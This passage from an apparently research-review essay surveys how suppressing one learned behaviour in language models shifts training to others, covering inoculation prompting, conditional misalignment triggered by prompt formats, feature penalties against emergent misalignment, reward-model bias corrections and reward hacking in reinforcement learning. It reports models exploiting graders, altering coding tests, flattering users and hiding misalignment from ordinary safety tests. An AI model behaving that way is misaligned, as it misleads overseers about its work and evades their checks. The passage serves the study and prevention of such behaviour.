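If this account is right, a prompt that elicits more of the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning should, when used during fine-tuning, leave less of it afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings. They measured how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the behaviour before fine-tuning, then how well it reduced what the model learned of that behaviour when used during fine-tuning.

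| Training answers | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation between elicitation and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Code that returns only the value the visible test expects | Passing that test but failing others | 0.57 |
| Ratings of restaurant reviews, high whenever the review mentions ambiance | Rating by ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths answers that praise users, who are always right | Agreeing with users who are wrong | 0.57 |
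| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | 0.69 |

Inoculation helped in all four settings. Every training example in the coding task was a hack, but two of the four inoculation prompts still led a Qwen 2 model to write more correct solutions than it had before training. In the review task, the test data reversed the link between ambiance and rating, and the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the proxy. Most prompts that told the model the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Four of the five prompts asking for mean or harassing replies reduced harassment more than a polite instruction added only at test time.

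The correlations support the forecast but make it seem more useful for choosing among good candidates than it is. They include neutral and unrelated instructions as well as inoculation prompts, so each correlation partly reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant text. Small changes to a relevant prompt could matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" did poorly.

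Instructions to praise the user reduced how often the model praised users who were wrong, but didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt blocked the behaviour it asked for, while the model still learned the other one. This is what we would expect if each outcome had its own prediction error.

The forecast failed for Qwen 2 on the coding task. None of the inoculation prompts made the untrained model hack, yet they protected it. Wichers and colleagues say the model didn't hack because it had not learned to follow instructions. The logarithmic formula offers a possible explanation for why such a prompt could still help. Raising a hack's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would rarely produce a hack in a test, but it would remove about half of the 13 units needed to reach a probability of 0.5. If this explanation is right, the probability that a model assigns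 to the training answers would be a better guide than a count of its visible hacks.

A result from Tan and colleagues is harder to explain. They told one model to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. After fine-tuning on those lists, another copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A training prompt expressing hatred of owls prevented this increase, but one expressing love of birds didn't. They suggest that the copy had learned to give the word "owl" more weight, not to love owls. The model may therefore be learning something other than the trait the experimenters describe, and the prompt has to match what it is learning.

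Wichers and colleagues also give a simple equation for what happens without the prompt:

change in the trait = k × (level that training rewards − level the prompt already elicits)

The factor k is the share of the change from training that carries over to ordinary requests. Suppose the training answers score 80 for playfulness and the untrained model scores 30 by default. If k is 1, ordinary training adds 50 points. A training prompt that already elicits 70 leaves only 10 points to add. If the prompt elicits 90, training has to lower the score by 10 points, so the model becomes less playful on ordinary requests than it was before training. An experiment with GPT-4.1 mini produced a case of this over-inoculation.

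The same experiment shows that blocking an unwanted trait can also remove an intended one. Inoculating against brevity worked well when the intended trait was playfulness, but when the intended trait was empathy and the unwanted one was playfulness, inoculation suppressed both. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so a request for playfulness also left little error for the model to learn empathy from.

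### Blocking or a new trigger

A competing explanation is that the model learns the unwanted behaviour but ties it to the training prompt. The behaviour would then disappear when the prompt is removed, whether or not the prompt had ever predicted it. A random string in every training example could have the same effect.

This would be overshadowing, not blocking, because the prompt would take a share of whatever the model is learning even if it predicted nothing at first. Blocking requires a prompt that already predicts the trait before training. The prompt should then suppress only that trait, and training should add little to the behaviour it elicits. If the effect is overshadowing, even an irrelevant prompt should work, and it should weaken wanted and unwanted traits alike and become a stronger trigger with training.

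Several results support blocking. In their coding task, Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, protected far less than requests to hack. They also found that k was close to 1 across 32 measurements with GPT-4.1 mini, so nearly all of what the model learned under the prompt carried over to requests without it. If the prompt had captured the learning, k would have been much smaller.

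Tan and colleagues compared prompts used while fine-tuning models to write insecure code. This training causes emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour tend to become harmful on unrelated topics. Telling the model that it was malicious, or that its code often contained subtle errors, largely prevented the wider harm. A meaningless trigger string didn't, and neither did a prompt worded much like the second one but with no mention of errors. Models fine-tuned with the two effective prompts still wrote insecure code when the prompts were removed, so the prompts didn't account for everything the models had learned.

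There is also good evidence for new triggers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. When asked its name in the distinctive format of those 90 examples, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time. They then tried inoculation, training ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time. Adding the instruction brought the rate close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

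Blocking alone can't explain that. An instruction to adopt an unexpected character doesn't specify Hitler, so the models presumably learned the connection during fine-tuning. Other prompts also triggered the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, though the rates varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a famous person of the 20th century might give, suppressed the persona in every run, and it returned only under very similar prompts.

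Informal replications with smaller models point to a mixture of the two effects. Irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed traits, although in a version of the Spanish and capitals task they made the traits spread more. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt, so that no fixed phrase appeared throughout training, often restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. The replications also exposed a third possibility. If the prompt instructs the model to produce exactly what the training answers contain, the model has almost nothing left to learn, and a low rate of the unwanted trait is then a sign that it learned little overall rather than that it learned selectively.

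Misalignment can become dependent on context even without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, a failure that ordinary safety tests would have missed. The helpful conversations contradicted the behaviour only in ordinary contexts, not in coding ones, so the model could learn to treat the format as a better predictor of when the behaviour applied.

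Researchers can partly predict which prompts will act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal state just before it answers a new prompt with its state under the training prompt. The closer the two states were, the more strongly the new prompt brought the behaviour back. This closeness predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from Qwen2.5 models and two behaviours. It would explain why contradicting the training prompt offers little protection, since a negated instruction can put the model in nearly the same state. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness for a learned word meant to isolate bad behaviour. Negating the prompt that contained the word, or replacing the word with English synonyms,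 often still produced misaligned answers.

### When the model writes the training answers

One experiment separates the two accounts more directly, by varying how well the prompt predicts the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, and collected the results. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 under the same instruction, either on falsehoods it had written itself or on ones by another model, Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 already tended to produce its own answers under that prompt, so there was less prediction error for training to attach to anything. (They discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a", since otherwise there would have been almost nothing to learn.)

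With the instruction restored at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own falsehoods, and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own falsehoods, variants of the instruction that asked for obvious or right answers triggered no misalignment. In tests with two other models, the less probable the training answers were under the model, the more misalignment such prompts triggered. An error-driven rule predicts this pattern, but the pattern isn't dependable, because in a similar experiment training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

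A prompt can therefore have both effects at once. It prevents learning to the extent that it already predicts the behaviour, and it competes with the ordinary context for any remaining error. In preliminary experiments on coding and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation may protect less well over more training steps. Under the basic rule, by contrast, a completely blocked cue stays blocked however long training lasts. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training gradually overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. If so, the prompt would stop predicting the behaviour and the error would return.

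### Removing the general solution from inside

A model trained on bad financial advice can fit the data in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice about money, or become harmful in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why models so often learn the general solution as still an open question. Tan and colleagues mention Turner and colleagues' suggestion that the general solution is more stable.

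Trainers can intervene on the general solution directly if they can find it in the model's activations. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) removes chosen directions from the activations during training. In terms of cue competition, this deletes cues, so the model has to fit the training answers with the remaining features. The deleted features should regain their old influence once the ablation stops. Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues, instead pushes the activations towards the unwanted trait during training, so it is closer to inoculation without a prompt.

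Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead. They fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. First they had to find the features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of more interpretable features, and went through three steps:

1. List the features whose activity changed most when ordinary fine-tuning made the model misaligned.
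2. Keep those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one when the experimenters turned them up or down.
3. Rank the survivors by how much they could change behaviour without making the answers incoherent, and select 20.

They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of the 20 features moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of bad training data, a well-chosen penalty reduced general misalignment by 93% on average, while the models' success at the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms.

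So the model could learn a mostly narrow solution, and it did when the general one was penalised. Penalising 20 random features did nothing, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most helped only partly. A feature can change a great deal in training without controlling the behaviour, so anyone forecasting the next solution should rank features by their effect, as Alavi did with proxies in pictures. Penalising any departure from the original model's outputs also reduced misalignment, but the model typically learned the narrow task less well for the same reduction.

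Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but penalising only the last three added to reach that number had little effect. The features seem to have been partly interchangeable, so the model could use others until the penalty covered enough of them.

### What came back under the penalty

The narrow solution didn't last when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the penalty on, and misalignment gradually returned. It was about 32% after two passes through the data, even though a weaker penalty had held it to 21% after one pass.

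The experimenters considered three explanations for the return of misalignment. The 20 features might have changed their meaning, but this is less likely because the autoencoder still described the activations well. The later layers, which the penalty couldn't reach, might have rebuilt the behaviour on their own, but misalignment also returned when the experimenters froze those layers. The remaining explanation was that the model used other features in the penalised layer or before it. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's as the fine-tuned model generated each word eliminated the misalignment. A new search then found further features in the same layer that could influence the behaviour, and penalising these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

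This is substitution inside the model. The behaviour was weak after the first pass and grew with further training, so unmasking alone doesn't explain it. It could be growth if the replacement features already had some influence on harmful answers, or discovery if training gave them that role. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts such a shift when, as here, some features are penalised while the training data still fully reward bad advice. The first search shortlisted more than 20 features. If the replacements were the next features on that list, the ranking would have predicted them.

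The return of the general solution suggests that it has some advantage in fitting the data, but because the penalty stayed on throughout, this doesn't show which solution the model would settle on without one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without a penalty by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with a preference for the general solution, but the search may have missed a narrow one. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning, on the test questions alone, could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards, so a model's history helps predict where a new behaviour will spread.

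Differences in answer length can distort measurements of how fast a solution disappears or returns. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but most of that speed came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When answer lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An experimenter who changes the typical answer length while switching a penalty on or off could therefore mistake a response to length for a preference between two solutions.

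## Penalising one bias in a learned reward

Training from human preferences instead of fixed answers involves two learners. A reward model learns from comparisons which answers people like, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Trainers can remove a proxy such as length from the score without retraining the reward model, but the language model's other habits may still change.

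### From comparisons to behaviour

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe the usual recipe. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The reward model scores both, and training raises the probability it gives to the annotator's choice, which is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of the rejected answer − score of the chosen answer))

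If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other, it assigns a 73% probability to that choice, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. The model is trained with the same logistic loss as the image classifiers, applied to the difference between the two answers' scores. Annotators tend to choose detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be long, so the model can divide its weight between detail and length, as the image classifiers could between the webbed feet and the lake.

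The trainers then freeze the reward model and train the language model, which they call the policy, to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is the language model as it was before this training. The divergence grows as the policy makes its own answers more probable than the reference model did, and β sets how much that costs. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

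probability under the reference model × exp(reward ÷ β)

With β at 1, if one answer scores two points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows 7.4 times. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, so in theory training only changes how often existing answers appear. In practice, a new answer can be hard to tell from one that used to be very rare, because a 14-point lead would make a one-in-a-million answer common.

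### What happens to the other features

Lamparth and colleagues describe each answer by features such as its length, its stated confidence and its sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). They fit a weighted sum of these features to the reward on a fixed set of test answers, and treat each weight as a measure of how much the reward relies on that feature. A "single-axis mitigation" is any change to the reward that brings one weight closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts that weight times its feature from every score, which leaves the other weights fitted on those answers unchanged.

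The policy's behaviour on the other features can change all the same. Suppose the features of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and the reward is a weighted sum with weights g. Multiplying that distribution by exp(reward ÷ β) shifts its mean and leaves its spread alone, so the trained policy's average features are

S × g ÷ β

Removing the weight on feature i therefore changes feature j by

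−S_ji × g_i ÷ β

The appendix of Lamparth and colleagues' paper gives the same result for two features with correlation ρ. If the first has weight a, the second changes by −ρa/β.

For example, suppose the reward has weights of 1 on length, 0.3 on confidence and 0.6 on flattery. β is 1, and every feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In the reference model's answers, length correlates at −0.5 with confidence, because hedging adds words, and at 0.4 with flattery. Confidence and flattery are uncorrelated.

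| Feature | Weight | Average while length is rewarded | Average after removing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1, then 0 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Confidence rises by 0.5 and flattery falls by 0.4, though neither weight has changed. Flattery is still the more exaggerated of the two, so the largest proxy afterwards is not the one that grew. The rise in confidence is closest to unmasking, because the reward favoured confident answers from the start but favoured long answers more, and long answers tended to hedge.

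Removing a feature from the reward model's scores weakens the features that occur with it and strengthens those that tend to be present when it is absent. Salience in the Rescorla-Wagner rule has no such effect. Under that rule, cues that appear together compete, so deleting one strengthens the others. The forecast for a score adjustment depends on how features covary in the policy's own answers, so the same correction could make one language model's answers more confident and another's less confident. If the developers retrain the reward model instead of adjusting its scores, cues compete again, and a feature that occurs with length, such as the number of paragraphs, could gain weight.

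The formula doesn't require a normal distribution. For a small cut in one weight, it holds for any reward, provided that S is the covariance among the current policy's answers to the same prompt. The effects of large cuts are less predictable because the covariance changes as the weight is reduced. Lamparth and colleagues also work out a case where the reward contains the square of the targeted feature. With their settings, the policy's answers vary more in that feature than the reference model's do, and each change is a quarter larger than S alone would give.

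Removing one bias can also increase the effect of another under GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose length and confidence vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have weights of 2 and 1 in the reward. The rewards then have a standard deviation of 2.24, so one unit of confidence adds 0.45 after the division. If length is removed, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the same unit adds 1. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, in general, rescaling rewards during training changes the effective β. A length penalty strong enough to widen the spread of rewards would reduce the effect of confidence.

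### The length-penalty experiment

To see substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on general prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading open reward model, minus λ points for every hundred tokens. They used four random seeds for each λ value (0, 4 and 8) and capped training answers at 256 tokens.

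| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
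| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At λ = 8, length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy and both measures of calibration changed by statistically significant amounts. MMLU accuracy held steady, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift in both.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality, while a length penalty discourages hedging. The claim about confidence has good support. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including this one, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When the phrase was added to the right answer, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

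Confidence changed in the direction the covariance formula predicts, if hedging does make this model's answers longer. The formula also predicts changes in proportion to λ. Length and confidence roughly fit that prediction, since length fell by 16 tokens and then 18, and confidence rose by 0.02 each time. TriviaQA accuracy fits less well, because it fell by 0.04 and then 0.11. The sizes of the changes can't be checked against the formula, because with β at 0.02 it would multiply the odds of an answer by about 55 for each token saved, other things being equal, and 600 training steps with rescaled rewards produced a far smaller shift.

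The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy. Perhaps the penalised model left out steps that would have led it to the right answer, which might not show up on MMLU, where only a single letter counts. Accuracy also varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the new policy's answers, or whether the policy refused more questions.

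The penalty did more than cancel a preference for length; it made the policy favour shorter answers. At λ = 8, the answers were shorter than before any training. Without the penalty, they had grown by only 12 tokens, though the cap left them little room to grow.

### Two checks on the covariance forecast

Sycophancy can be used to test the formula. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. The formula therefore predicts that a length penalty should increase endorsement, but the penalised policies didn't become significantly more sycophantic.

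The test isn't fair, because the training experiment measured whether a model gave in when a user objected, not whether it took a user's side. Even in the Reddit data, length had no reliable link with a plain verdict on who was at fault. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy trained to exploit only verbosity also became more sycophantic. A forecaster would have to measure the covariance for the particular model, prompts and kind of sycophancy.

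The other check comes from Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They subtracted 0.001 points per character from two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, and tested them on pairs of answers with a known better one. For each feature they reported accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer had more of it and pairs in which it had less. The difference between the two, which is large when a reward model leans on the feature, changed as follows:

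| Feature | GRM before | GRM with penalty | FsfairX before | FsfairX with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6 | −2.9 | 17.2 | 8.3 |
| Number of paragraphs | 2.1 | −3.1 | 17.6 | 5.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 8.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Overlap with the prompt | 2.3 | 3.3 | −3.0 | 0.7 |

Longer answers usually have more paragraphs and exclamation marks, and in both models the penalty lowered those differences along with length. Overlap is the share of an answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt, so it should tend to be higher in short answers, and it rose in both models. The covariance account predicts all of these directions. But the increases in overlap are small, and the pairs were written in advance, so these results don't show what a policy trained on these rewards would do.

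Shinoda and colleagues' method targets five biases at once by suppressing the neurons most associated with them. Paragraph count was one of the five, but the method slightly lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. They suspect that the interventions interfered with one another.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues sort outcomes by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one.

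| True quality | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality. Their category is broader than substitution as defined here because it includes cases where the other proxy falls.

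Most benchmarks for reward models use answers that somebody wrote in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a test can distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. Their proof uses three features, of which the third is true quality and the other two are proxies. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes the first. In the test answers the features are unrelated. The proof then considers four reference models that differ only in how the first proxy varies with the other two features. With β at 1, and 0.25 for a value that the proof leaves open, the covariance formula gives:

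| Covariance of first proxy with second | Covariance of first proxy with quality | Change in second proxy | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the test answers are identical in all four rows, so every test score is too. That remains true if the testers know the exact quality of every answer. (In the middle two rows the second proxy falls. Reversing the sign of its covariance would make it rise, with the same classification.)

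Such tests still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well the resulting policies did after reinforcement learning. A higher score made a good policy more likely but didn't guarantee one.

The choice of test answers can determine what the correction removes. In one simulation, the reward model had learned a curved preference for a feature that was not itself part of true quality. The feature's estimated weight was 1.0 on one set of answers and −1.4 on another set where the feature was typically lower. With the same reward model and reference model, subtracting the first estimate lowered true quality by 0.10, while subtracting the second raised it by 0.14.

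A second theorem states that it would be enough to compare answers from the policies before and after the correction, measuring true quality and every other proxy. The theorem follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. The comparison requires a complete list of proxies, the same difficulty that Scimeca and colleagues met with the unlabelled cue in photographs of faces. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the necessary measurements or measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

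An experimenter can forecast the next proxy without training a policy if the test answers come from the reference model and β is known. The experimenter weights each answer by exp(reward ÷ β), first with the original reward and then with the corrected one, and compares the weighted average of each feature. Like Alavi's ranking of proxies in pictures, this method relies on measurements made beforehand. It becomes unreliable when the trained policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely writes, which is also when surprises are most likely.

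### Biases that yield to a linear fix

Fein and colleagues' correction edits the reward model's final hidden states. To find a direction for verbosity, they averaged these states over long correct answers to school maths problems, did the same for short correct answers, and took the difference. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each answer's hidden state before the model scored the answer, as in iterative nullspace projection.

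The length test compared an incorrect answer of 184 words with two versions of a correct answer, a short one averaging 171 words and a verbose one averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Projection narrowed the gap in both kinds of model, since it removes the length component whether the model rewards or penalises length.

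It also reduced the penalty on hedging, and for three of the five models it reduced a preference for answers in particular positions in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, depending on the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues later compared this projection method with a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the usual score for each length and subtracts it. They had a small language model write 64 answers per prompt and let each of the five reward models pick the best. Across all prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those, calibration raised the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.12, while projection reduced it to 0.04. Calibration changed one model's correlation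 from 0.07 to −0.14, so a mild preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

On general prompts, calibration improved the chosen answers for two reward models and worsened them for two. Projection improved them for four and worsened them for one. Nobody measured the other proxies in the chosen answers, so the worse results could come from either overcorrecting the penalised bias or substituting another proxy.

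To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Projection, the linear fix, couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The reward models also scored answers partly by how typical they were of particular language models' writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues expect a linear fix to work poorly here too, because style and content are closely linked.

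After developers remove the biases they can, these two will remain. A policy trained on the corrected reward can still exploit them, even if neither grows, so they are reasonable candidates for the next proxy. However, Fein and colleagues measured reward models and didn't train policies to see which bias a policy would exploit next.

### Does superconditioning explain the overshoot?

Corrections for length often go too far. The newer reward models that penalised verbosity were trained on data that their developers had curated to remove a preference for length. When Shinoda and colleagues trained a Llama model on preferences labelled by GRM, its answers grew from 1,968 to 2,193 characters, but with the length penalty they shrank to 1,571. In another study from Lamparth and colleagues' survey, Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. The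 resulting policy's answers fell from 198 tokens to 125, and a judge preferred them in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's answers in 45%.

After an overshoot, length counts against an answer, like a cue with negative strength. This would be superconditioning only if other features also gained more weight than they would if length were neutral.

This can't happen when trainers subtract a penalty from a frozen reward model's scores, because the other weights are fixed. The policy may still behave as though it had happened. In the earlier example with length, confidence and flattery, subtracting 1 per unit of length brings the weight on length to zero. Subtracting 2 instead would raise average confidence from 0.3 to 0.8 but lower flattery from 0.6 to 0.2, whereas superconditioning should strengthen every cue that accompanies the penalised one.

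Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the length-penalty experiment, is one of the models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected. On general prompts it still mildly preferred longer answers, with a correlation of 0.13 between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, so whether it was overcorrected depended on the task. The penalty may therefore have had little length bias to remove, and much of what the experiment measured could be the effect of penalising length in a model that was not strongly biased towards it.

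Superconditioning is still possible when developers retrain the reward model on curated comparisons, because the model's other weights can then grow. A negative weight on length doesn't show that the other weights grew, since ordinary learning alone would produce it if short answers won more often in the curated data. Fein and colleagues' five models differ in size, starting model and training data. All five penalised hedging, including the DeBERTa model, which still rewarded verbosity.

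A proper test would train copies of one reward model on three sets of comparisons: the original set, one in which length doesn't predict the choice, and one in which the shorter answer wins when quality is equal. It would then measure how strongly each copy prefers confident answers among answers of the same length. Superconditioning predicts the strongest preference in the third copy, provided that long, confident answers still win as often as before in the rest of its data.

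## Closing exploits during reinforcement learning

Training can reinforce only what the model has tried. Every answer has a length and a more or less confident tone, so a reward for those features affects the model from the first step of training. But a model may write thousands of answers before one exploits a coding test, if any does. When developers close one exploit, the next therefore depends on what the model already does occasionally and on what the grader would accept.

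### An exploit has to be tried first

Consider a model that chooses among a few fixed ways of answering. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, one training step changes its preference for each way of answering by an average of

learning rate × share of answers that use it × (its average reward − average reward of all answers)

The term in brackets resembles the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the group's average as the expectation. The share of answers takes the place of salience, but this share changes as the model learns.

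Suppose a model uses exploit A in 70% of its answers when developers close it. The model also uses exploit B in 6% of answers, and the grader accepts half of them. It uses exploit C in 2%, and the grader accepts 90% of those. On easier tasks, another 10% of answers are correct solutions, and on harder tasks only 1% are. All other answers fail. With a learning rate of 1, the first updates after A stops paying are:

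| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | −0.104 | −0.041 |
| Honest solutions | +0.085 | +0.009 |
| Exploit B | +0.021 | +0.027 |
| Exploit C | +0.015 | +0.017 |

Honest solutions gain most on easier tasks, and B gains most on harder ones. C gets a higher reward than B, but the model produces it too rarely for it to spread as fast. If B later makes up most of the answers, the average reward approaches 0.5 and B stops growing. C can then overtake B if the model still produces C.

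Lyu and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind on judges that accept some empty or meaningless answers to mathematics problems. They studied 14 patterns of such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their original model fitted any pattern, so they first fine-tuned the model to produce each one at a chosen rate. They then calculated each pattern's "exposure" by multiplying how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Models learned an exploit in 12 of the main training runs. The first pattern to increase sharply had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

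They also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer's patch would. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and acceptance rate predicted it in none. This is close to the forecast that developers need, but the runs restarted from the starting model, so they don't show what a model does after long practice with the exploit that the patch removes.

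Sometimes a second exploit replaced the first even though nobody had closed the first. Lyu and colleagues planted a frequent pattern and a higher-reward pattern in four runs, and the frequent one always spread first. In three of the runs, the higher-reward pattern had replaced it by the end of training. In the fourth, the higher-reward pattern had disappeared from the model's answers, so it could not overtake the frequent one. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a reliable cue also overtakes a salient one, but the reliable cue keeps appearing whatever the learner does.

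An exploit that is rare at the start of training takes longer to spread but can still do so. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small language model wrote stories about a forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that began in 7.8% of stories reached half of them in 11 steps, and one that began in 0.47% took 44. "Tuesday" began in 0.16% of stories, or about one in every five batches, and reached 48% after 100 steps. The spread of "Tuesday" also changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points each, although none of them earned a bonus.

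Developers can accidentally teach a model to try an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough for later reinforcement learning to bring the hacking rate close to 100%. Models that started without those examples did not reach that level.

### Hard tasks and the return of a failed exploit

Task difficulty mattered in Lyu and colleagues' experiment much as it does in the table. They ran each combination of judge and starting model on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. Models learned exploits only on the hard problems. On those, an accepted exploit was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, which gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem.

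*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes two small models that gave up an exploit and later returned to it in another form. The models solved coding problems in a setting that let them alter the tests. In the first ten steps they often did so, but the altered tests still rejected their code. They then turned to honest solutions until about step 25, when they went back to altering the tests, this time in a way that worked. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds.

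Whether and when the models went back to tampering depended on how much reward they got from honest work. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back sooner. Wu and Tang suggest that during the honest phase, the models learned more about what the grader would pass. The models may also have produced a few working versions of the tampering by chance, which training then amplified.

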